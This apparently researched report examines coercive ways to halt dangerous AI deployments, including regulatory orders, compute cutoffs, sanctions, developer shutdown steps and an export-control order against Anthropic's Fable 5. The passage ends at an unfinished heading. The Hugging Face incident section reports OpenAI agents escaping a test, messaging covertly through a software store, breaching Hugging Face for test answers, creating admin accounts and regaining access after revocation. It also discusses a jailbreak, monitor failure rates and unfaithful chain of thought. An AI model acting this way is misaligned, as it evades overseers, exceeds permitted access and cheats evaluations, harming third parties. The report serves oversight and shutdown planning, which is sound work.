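# Coercive options for stopping a dangerous AI deployment and their unintended side effects

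## Ways to stop a deployed AI system, and how to compare them

An AI deployment is an AI system in use, such as a chatbot sold to the public, a model that a company runs for its own staff, or an agent, which is a system that uses other software to carry out tasks by itself, such as placing orders, editing databases or sending messages. If a deployment turns out to be dangerous, its developer can usually withdraw it. If the developer refuses, disputes the danger or has lost the ability to act, others may force the system to stop. A regulator can order it off the market, network operators can block it, cloud companies can stop hosting it, and governments can impose sanctions. A state that fears a rival's system can sabotage or bomb the data centres behind it. These are all forms of coercion, which means making someone stop by threat, penalty or force rather than by agreement. A halt is any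 forced stop, whether partial or complete, temporary or permanent.

Governments have little practice at stopping deployed AI systems. The best-known case dates from June 2026, when a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) examined some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Two language models coded the cases, and the database holds only what people report, so the percentage is rough, and his breakdown of the reasons is more useful. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could often have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, there was mostly no technical means of stopping the system.

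### The parts of a deployment

A deployment needs several things at once, and each of them is a place where someone can stop it.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it. A developer can stop serving a model or delete it if it has kept the weights to itself, but it cannot recall weights it has published. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list tools for controlling a model after release, but concede that these are largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

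Weights do nothing without computing power, which means specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and the electricity to run them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat computing power as the main point of intervention. They add that once a dangerous system has been trained, controls on training matter less, and authorities have to restrict inference (running the finished model).

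Network access connects those chips to the outside through intermediaries, which are the firms a deployment depends on, such as cloud hosts, network operators, app stores and payment services.

Restricting access user by user is another way to stop a deployment, and it allows the finest control. A halt can leave a hospital connected, for example, while shutting out everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues list options that range from blocking single users and capping prompts per hour, through filtering outputs and forbidding high-stakes uses, to withdrawing the model from the market, cutting the power and destroying the model.

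Stopping a running agent is more complicated because an agent is more than its model. Perez separates the model, which only produces text, from the program around it, which turns that text into action. When a model is asked to send an email, it outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. The program is ordinary software, so revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it. However, different firms often run the program and the model, and stopping one leaves the other running.

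If a company's AI purchasing agent starts placing ruinous orders, the model's provider can stop the model from producing anything further, but instructions already issued may still go through. The company can cut the agent off from one supplier's website, but the agent's program may retry or find another route. Shutting down the server that runs the program leaves the model answering other customers, and the program can start again elsewhere. Cutting the electricity to a building stops everything running there, but may corrupt the logs that investigators would need. Perez counts six sites where a halt is possible (the model, its connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply) and finds that halting any one of them does not stop the whole system. Control of these sites is divided among the model provider, the company using the agent, the cloud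 operator, the chip maker or its regulator, and the power utility. Halting a site also doesn't undo what the agent has already finished, so completed orders stand until someone cancels them.

These six ways are not a complete list either. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They had coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them.

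Pulling the plug on a dangerous AI system works only under certain conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three: people must notice the danger in time, the danger must be in components they can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard. A chatbot on its developer's own servers may well meet all three. An agent that has copied itself to unknown machines fails the second. A system that balances a power grid could fail the third, much as abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the chemical release that the operators wanted to prevent.

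### Compellence, denial and the order of force

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished making an adversary act from taking what one wants. He coined the word "compellence" for a threat or penalty meant to make the target change course. For example, a regulator might threaten to fine a developer unless it withdraws a model. Brute force, by contrast, does not need the target's cooperation. Applied to a deployment, it amounts to denial, which means taking away the target's ability to continue, whatever it decides. A cloud host could do this by switching off the servers on which the model runs.

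Compellence and denial fail for different reasons. Compellence works only if the target can comply, minds the penalty, and believes the pressure will end once it gives in. A developer that has already released its model's weights cannot fully comply, however large the fine. Denial can work without the target's consent, but it has to reach every copy of the system and every substitute supply of chips, hosting or bandwidth. Many halts combine the two. For example, a government that orders a cloud company to drop a customer is compelling the company in order to deny the customer computing power.

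The table lists the options from mildest to most violent. A developer's own decision to shut down a model comes before all of them. It involves no coercion, but it shows how any halt affects people who relied on the system.

| Option | Who acts | Target | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order to restrict or withdraw a model | Regulator, ministry or court | Developer | Compellence |
| Blocking a service in one country | Government, through network operators and app stores | Intermediaries | Denial to users in that country |
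| Cutting off computing power or hosting | Cloud host or other supplier, alone or under orders | Intermediaries | Denial |
| Sanctions and chip export controls | One government or a coalition | Foreign developer and the state behind it | Both |
| Sabotage | State, usually in secret | Another state's or developer's equipment | Denial |
| Military strike | State | Another state | Denial; compellence while it is still a threat |
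| Measures against the infrastructure a system runs on | Governments and infrastructure operators | The system itself | Denial |

The ranking is loose, since a sanction that ruins a country's banks can hurt more people than a small act of sabotage. The last row is at the end for a different reason. It covers loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible, so there is no operator to threaten. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown fairly straightforward while such a system stays inside data centres, but they are unsure it is feasible at all once the system has spread across personal computers. The measures they suggest for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid, which would mostly affect people who had nothing to do with the system, and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons to disable electronics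 over a wide area.

### Four measures for comparing them

Effectiveness measures what share of the dangerous activity a halt ends, and for how long. It differs from compliance because a company may fully obey an order while a competitor still offers the same capability.

Side effects are the harms and changes that a halt causes beyond its purpose. O'Brien and colleagues expected a full shutdown to break applications that customers had built on a model, and in some industries to cause large economic losses or deaths. Their 2023 warning is a forecast, but the reasoning is simple. A shutdown does more harm when people rely on the system for more of their work.

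Blame concerns whom the public, courts and other states hold responsible for the harm the system did and the damage the halt did. It affects what officials are willing to try. Damage from a halt, such as a hospital losing its software, is easier to identify than harm the halt prevented, which has no victims.

A halt is legitimate if the party that imposed it had the right to do so. Perez breaks much of this question down into who may stop what, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Legitimacy is separate from effectiveness, since a fully lawful halt can achieve nothing, and a state can stop a system illegitimately, for example by destroying a neighbour's data centre on a suspicion it will not explain.

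### A simple test for a halt

Every option for halting a system can go wrong in the same two ways. The first is displacement, in which users, operators or the activity itself move to a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues note in passing that customers whose applications break may switch to a competitor. Switching is an inconvenience for a harmless customer, but if someone using the model to write malware switches, the halt may have achieved nothing.

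A false alarm is a halt of a system that was not dangerous enough to justify it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an international "Off Switch" for AI. They acknowledge that false alarms could be costly, and they leave open how to balance false alarms against missed dangers and who should control the switch. They also warn that using it too late could mean losing everything.

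A short formula puts these considerations together:

net benefit = p × H × (1 − d) − C

Here p is the chance that the system would cause harm H if left running, d is the share of that harm that would happen anyway through displacement, and C is the harm from side effects. The first part is the expected harm that the halt prevents. It depends on the danger being real, whereas the side effects occur even after a false alarm.

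In an invented example, a system has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $200 million. Halting it costs $60 million in side effects. If half the harm would happen anyway through substitutes (d = 0.5), the halt prevents $100 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of $40 million. If four fifths would happen anyway (d = 0.8), it prevents only $40 million, for a net loss of $20 million. The halt breaks even at d = 0.7. The system is equally dangerous in each case, but whether halting it is worthwhile depends on how easily its users can find another one.

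Of a hundred such halts at d = 0.5, ninety-eight would be false alarms, and two would catch a real danger and prevent $5 billion in losses each. The hundred halts would cost $6 billion in total, leaving a net benefit of $4 billion. Yet after almost every halt, critics would be able to say that nothing would have happened without it.

Partial halts can do better than complete ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cap on use prevents 30% of the expected harm, or $60 million, and costs only $10 million because hospitals and emergency services keep their access. Its net benefit is $50 million, more than that of the complete halt even in its favourable version. Barnett and Scher likewise want their switch to have levels that differ in duration and in the activities covered, so that authorities can fit the response to the threat.

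The formula assumes that the halt works. If copies keep running, or if instructions the system has already issued are still carried out, the halt prevents less harm than (1 − d) implies. The value of d can also exceed 1 if users leave a monitored service for an unmonitored open-weight model and do more damage there.

This comparison leaves out retaliation. C could in principle include the expected damage from a counter-strike or a trade war, but that damage depends on what another government chooses to do, and it may exceed H. Retaliation hardly matters for a legal order against a domestic company, but it may outweigh the other factors for a military strike.

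Irreversible harm also fits badly. Averaging over many cases makes sense if gains in one can make up for losses in another, but nobody recovers from a catastrophe on the scale that Barnett and Scher fear. If H is human extinction, almost any halt passes at almost any p, so the test is too permissive to guide a choice between options. Some halts can also cause irreversible harm, most obviously by starting a war.

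The sum also doesn't show who bears the cost. The same $60 million may slightly inconvenience millions of subscribers or ruin a few small firms. The distribution also affects who is inclined to act. A developer bears much of C and perhaps little of H, so it has reason to wait too long, while a foreign government that bears hardly any of C has reason to act too soon.

The least reliable estimate is p. With the figures above and d = 0.5, the halt breaks even at a probability of 1.2%. It loses $10 million at 1% and gains $90 million at 3%, and nobody can currently measure the danger of a new AI system precisely enough to distinguish between those two probabilities. The developer usually knows the most about the danger, but Perez points out that it also designs the tests, interprets the results and has a financial and reputational stake in keeping the system running.

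## What happens when a developer shuts a model down

A court or regulator that orders an AI model off the market usually leaves the shutdown to the developer, which controls the servers and knows how the system fits together. The shutdown takes several steps, and the developer can miss something at each one.

### The steps of a shutdown

The developer first refuses new requests. It removes the model from the menu in its app and returns an error to customers' software that tries to reach the model through its programming interface. This works within minutes but doesn't affect work already in progress.

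Ending the sessions in progress is harder. Stopping a chat mid-sentence does little harm, but an agent may be halfway through moving a company's files. Controls that can stop only part of a deployment help. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

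The developer then revokes the agents' credentials, the passwords and digital keys they use to log in to other systems. Otherwise, the program around a stopped model may still hold a valid key. A developer can cancel only the keys it issued, so a customer who gave an agent access to the company mailbox has to withdraw that access itself.

Cutting computing power stops any copies of the model that the earlier steps missed, provided the developer knows where every copy is running. Customers still need a model to use, so the developer may redirect their requests to an older one. The developer has to prepare this fallback in advance and check that the older model lacks the dangerous behaviour.

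Finally, the developer puts the weights and logs in secure storage. Deleting the weights would destroy evidence and make the shutdown impossible to reverse if the alarm was false. But someone can steal a stored copy, so very few people should have access to it.

Some AI systems have kept working after people told them to stop, so none of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation.

### The Hugging Face incident

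OpenAI took most of these steps after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, in July 2026. The main model involved was a research prototype in an internal test, so no customers depended on it. The details come from OpenAI's own technical report, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings.

The test measured how well agents could exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the agents could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They found a way to leave each other messages in an internal software store, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test.

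OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded the software store and knocked it offline. OpenAI revoked their credentials, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, because revoking their credentials closed one route but didn't change the model or the task that led it to cheat.

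The real shutdown followed another alert on 19 July. By the end of the next day, responders had stopped the test, blocked anyone from restarting it, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked the weights and reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down. On 25 July, it stopped all remaining training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version, which had been handling little traffic.

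OpenAI took ten days after the alert to reach the last known copy, even though it had built the model, ran it on its own systems and had mobilised the whole company. A developer whose model runs in thousands of customers' products should expect a longer search.

Keeping records also helped responders trace the incident. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account, which helped them connect their own alert to the break-in Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

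### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed its rule for stopping agents. An automated monitor now reads the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something worrying, and it pages responders around the clock for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

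Under the new rule, doubt is enough reason to pause. In June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The June responders correctly worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board, but misjudged how serious this was. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe and the staff had not dismissed it as harmless. OpenAI says it is also defining levels of severity and deciding who may pause an activity or approve restarting it.

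OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the monitors it already had were not running on this test. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after investigating July's incident, so that incident is easier to catch than the next one will be. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motives, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor failed to catch half of the attacks even once and caught only eight every time.

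Half an hour can also be too long, because on 11 July the agents needed only 29 minutes to get from uploading a malicious file to sharing Hugging Face's credentials with one another. A warning a day earlier would have left plenty of time to respond, but one during the break-in would not have. OpenAI is therefore working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems. A false alarm that automatically ends a test wastes some computing time and delays research, but one that shut down a product would cut off customers before anyone had checked whether the alarm was real.

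### Copies the developer cannot reach

Large developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies, which may run them in their own data centres. To stop those copies, the developer needs the cloud company to act, and both need a list of every region where the model is running and every customised version in use. OpenAI's late discovery shows how easily even a single company can miss one.

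If someone has stolen the weights, the developer can fix the security flaw but cannot get the copy back. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. After that, Meta could not stop people from running the model, even if it stopped distributing it.

Shutting a model down only partly contains agents that are already active on outside systems. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents worked through a storage account belonging to another company's customer and an application on the cloud platform Modal. The model was still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents from deciding on further actions, but it could not clean up other companies' systems. Hugging Face, for example, had to replace its own stolen credentials. Other agents can also use what earlier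 agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

Open-weight models are the hardest to stop. Each download works without any connection to the developer, and users can modify it and upload it again under another name. The developer can take down the original file, withdraw the licence and ask hosting sites to remove copies. Businesses with lawyers will probably stop using the model, but someone using it for fraud has no reason to. Withdrawing an open-weight model may therefore end many of its harmless uses but few of the dangerous ones.

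### Businesses and safety-critical uses

The Fable 5 order came three days after the model's launch. The law firm Steptoe then warned that any team that had standardised on one model had just seen how it could become unavailable without notice. It advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model.

Customers who replace a model have to adapt the systems they built around it. An insurer that sorts claims with a model, for instance, will have written its instructions to suit how that model behaves. A replacement may classify borderline claims differently or format its answers differently, and the insurer's software may then reject those answers or, worse, accept them and misfile the claims.

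In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a popular earlier model, for most people without warning. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 13% described a practical dependence on the model. The owner of a creative business, for example, called the model's sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts of people upset enough to protest, so they show what kinds of harm occurred but not how many ChatGPT users suffered them.

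When a model stops in a safety-critical setting, the harm depends largely on what people can do in the first few minutes. Doctors who use a model to write up their notes can go back to typing. A hospital that relies on one to pick out urgent test results needs someone to take over immediately, and may no longer have that person on shift. Switching off the same model can therefore be safe in one department and dangerous in another. The developer often cannot tell which case it is dealing with, because it sees the requests but not what the customer does with the answers.

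### Users attached to a companion

People who use a chatbot as a friend or partner can lose something that no other product replaces for them. The best-studied case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Users found that companions that had flirted with them the day before now changed the subject.

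*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts with words suggesting mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). Negative posts had not risen in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the rise was probably not a coincidence. Still, 63 posts is a small number, and distressed users may simply have posted more than contented ones. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

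*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive comparison, covers 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company withdrew or altered an AI companion, half of them at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of these, the team used software to detect signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the two weeks after it, using unrelated communities to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes, and language associated with grief became more intense. Reactions were worse on several measures when users lost a way of relating to their companion and when the company offered no help with the transition.

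These findings probably overstate the effect of a typical change, because Do and colleagues included a case only if users had visibly objected to it or the companion had disappeared altogether. They also measured the language of whole communities rather than the health of individuals, and two weeks is too short to show lasting harm.

Many people used GPT-4o as a companion, though it was not designed as one. About 27% of the posts in Lai's sample expressed emotional attachment to it, roughly twice the share that described practical dependence. OpenAI restored the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and protest peaked around that date.

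In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the #keep4o campaign through both removals and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A smaller OpenAI model sorted the posts by content. In 37% of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and in 28% they argued that no alternative was equivalent. As in Lai's study, these are the views of campaigners, and because accounts averaged about ten posts each, the most active campaigners have a lot of weight in the results.

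Users' attachment to a dangerous model can also make it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. OpenAI gave way to such opposition in August 2025, over what it had presented as a routine upgrade. A developer that withdrew a model for safety reasons would face the same pressure, possibly without being able to publish the evidence for its decision.

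This doesn't mean a developer should leave a harmful companion running. In late 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats after legal pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, although several users described it as "absolute hell".

### Fallback models and advance notice

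A good fallback, such as an older model, reduces the side effects of a halt by keeping customers working. It can also reduce displacement, since people with a tolerable substitute have less reason to leave. Fallbacks suit businesses better than companion users, because an older model can still summarise contracts but may seem like a stranger to someone grieving for a particular personality.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the most generous kind of fallback, a return to the original companion. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at an average of 50.6 out of 100 if they could not switch back and 39.0 if they could. When the companion had not changed, the averages were 8.5 without that option and 16.2 with it. The option removed only part of the distress caused by a cold companion, and an imagined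 loss is a weak guide to a real one. After a safety shutdown, the developer usually cannot offer this option, because the original is the model it considers dangerous.

Uncertainty about whether a model will return can make a shutdown harder on users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts in five Reddit communities and found that people who believed a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. This is a problem for emergency halts, since often nobody knows at the start how long they will last. A developer that cannot promise an outcome can still announce when it will next decide whether to restore the model.

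Advance notice gives businesses time to test a replacement and individuals time to save conversations or say goodbye. Software companies commonly mark a feature as outdated and tell users what to switch to before removing it. For AI models, *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual changes, clear retirement dates and a short period when both the old and new models are available. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those who were more attached.

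But the dangerous model keeps running during the notice period. The hypothetical halt in the previous section prevents $100 million of expected harm and causes $60 million in side effects. Two weeks' notice might cut the side effects to $40 million. If the harm would be spread evenly over a year, waiting gives up about $4 million of the benefit to save $20 million, so notice is well worth giving. But if half the harm would come in the first two weeks, waiting gives up $50 million to save the same $20 million. Criminals would also learn how long they have left to use the model, and anyone trying to steal the weights would learn their deadline. A rule that allows 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm leaves no time to warn customers.

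Even if a developer switches a model off without notice, it can still let people export their conversations, refund subscriptions and direct distressed users to support, and it can prepare all of this beforehand. Few companies have offered such help. Of the 30 cases that Do and colleagues collected, companies didn't give adequate warning in 20 and offered no practical help in 22. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users had about a week's notice but no way to take their companions with them.

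## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models without notice to customers, within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The models were back 19 days later.

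### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and stop the model from answering dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

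Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, set off the dispute almost by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Its researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 when they found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the matter with US officials on Friday 12 June.

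Officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. The models were still up when the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. By the source's account, the 90-minute deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived, though several reports treat it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter.

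### How an order about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

In the letter, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send either model abroad or give it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered visiting students in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as users abroad.

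Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address roughly shows where someone is, and a payment card shows which bank they use, but neither shows citizenship. Blocking every connection from abroad would still have left foreigners inside the United States using the models. Business accounts are even harder to check, since a developer may not know which of a customer's employees is using the model. The order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to obey it was to suspend both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

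Americans thus lost access even though the order did not mention them. Officials had, however, demanded a complete shutdown by phone that afternoon. President Trump's executive order of 2 June on AI security had set up voluntary cooperation with developers, but The Irish Times notes that it included no mechanism for stopping a release. Export law gave officials a way to do so, even though it deals with foreigners.

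### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said that the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that the administration had issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports his view that the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix the problem. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, other officials complained that the company had launched Fable 5 without waiting for a clearinghouse planned under the executive order.

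In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, answered questions in Congress about the order. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as the place where such assessments happen. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, so outsiders have had to judge the government's case from remarks like these.

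Anthropic is an interested party, since it had a product to get back on sale and had filed for a stock-market listing only weeks earlier. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length from the statement Anthropic published that night. The company wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that experts already knew about and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also says it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch. The Irish Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that according to people close to the matter, agencies within the Commerce Department itself had approved the launch days earlier.

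Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before sending the letter, and the model was still running when the letter arrived. They disagree about whether the company refused to fix the flaw. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the events, who said Anthropic had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could deal with it. But Anthropic already had some information, because Amazon had shared its findings. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow.

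Most likely, Anthropic declined to withdraw the model because it thought the flaw was too small to justify withdrawing it. Officials who thought the flaw was serious could easily have interpreted that argument as a refusal to fix it. Anthropic could hardly have fixed it that afternoon anyway. Security experts told the Financial Times that this kind of problem takes weeks to fix, and Anthropic announced its fix 18 days later.

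### The return of the models

Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and negotiations continued for more than two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Reddie (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

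The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models. They could vet a list of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, whereas almost anyone could open an account and use Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. If the aim was to make Anthropic change course, as Sacks said, the order worked as compellence. It is harder to tell how much of the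 change was new, since Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

### "Is informed" letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, can change export controls by publishing a rule, usually after inviting comments. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once. The company can apply for a licence, so the letter isn't formally a ban, but the company has to stop those exports until it gets one. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't necessarily go through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications receive. No such review took place in Anthropic's case.

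BIS has often used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and public restrictions have often followed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that using such a letter is not new, but that the breadth of this one is unprecedented. The letter covered every foreigner in the world and a product that export controls had not covered before.

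Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

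In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for restricting every foreign person on that basis, regardless of country or purpose. The letter applied to a Canadian writing contract software, although section 744.22 does not target Canada.

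### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The legality of the order depends largely on what counts as the export when people use Fable 5. If Anthropic sent the model's weights to a customer in Paris, it could hardly deny exporting something. But users never receive the weights. They send prompts to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, and receive text back.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. But a control limited to weights would affect only employees with access to them, not customers. It might also prevent some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the flaw that worried the government.

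The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working code for a cyberattack might qualify. A foreign user would clearly have received the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help someone make. It is also hard to explain under this theory why someone who uses Fable 5 to translate a menu should need a licence. Rozenshtein argues that to justify stopping all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this.

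Under the broadest theory, giving someone access to the running model is itself an export. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that letting someone send prompts is not such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown notes that BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

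Commerce's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If a foreign company can reproduce much of a model through access to it, using the model becomes closer to obtaining it. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule explicitly excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

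The analogy is useful but not conclusive, since distillation may become much easier than reverse engineering. BIS's past statements are a bigger problem for the government, because a court would want to know why the bureau had spent years telling cloud companies that remote use was not an export.

### The Legion lawsuit

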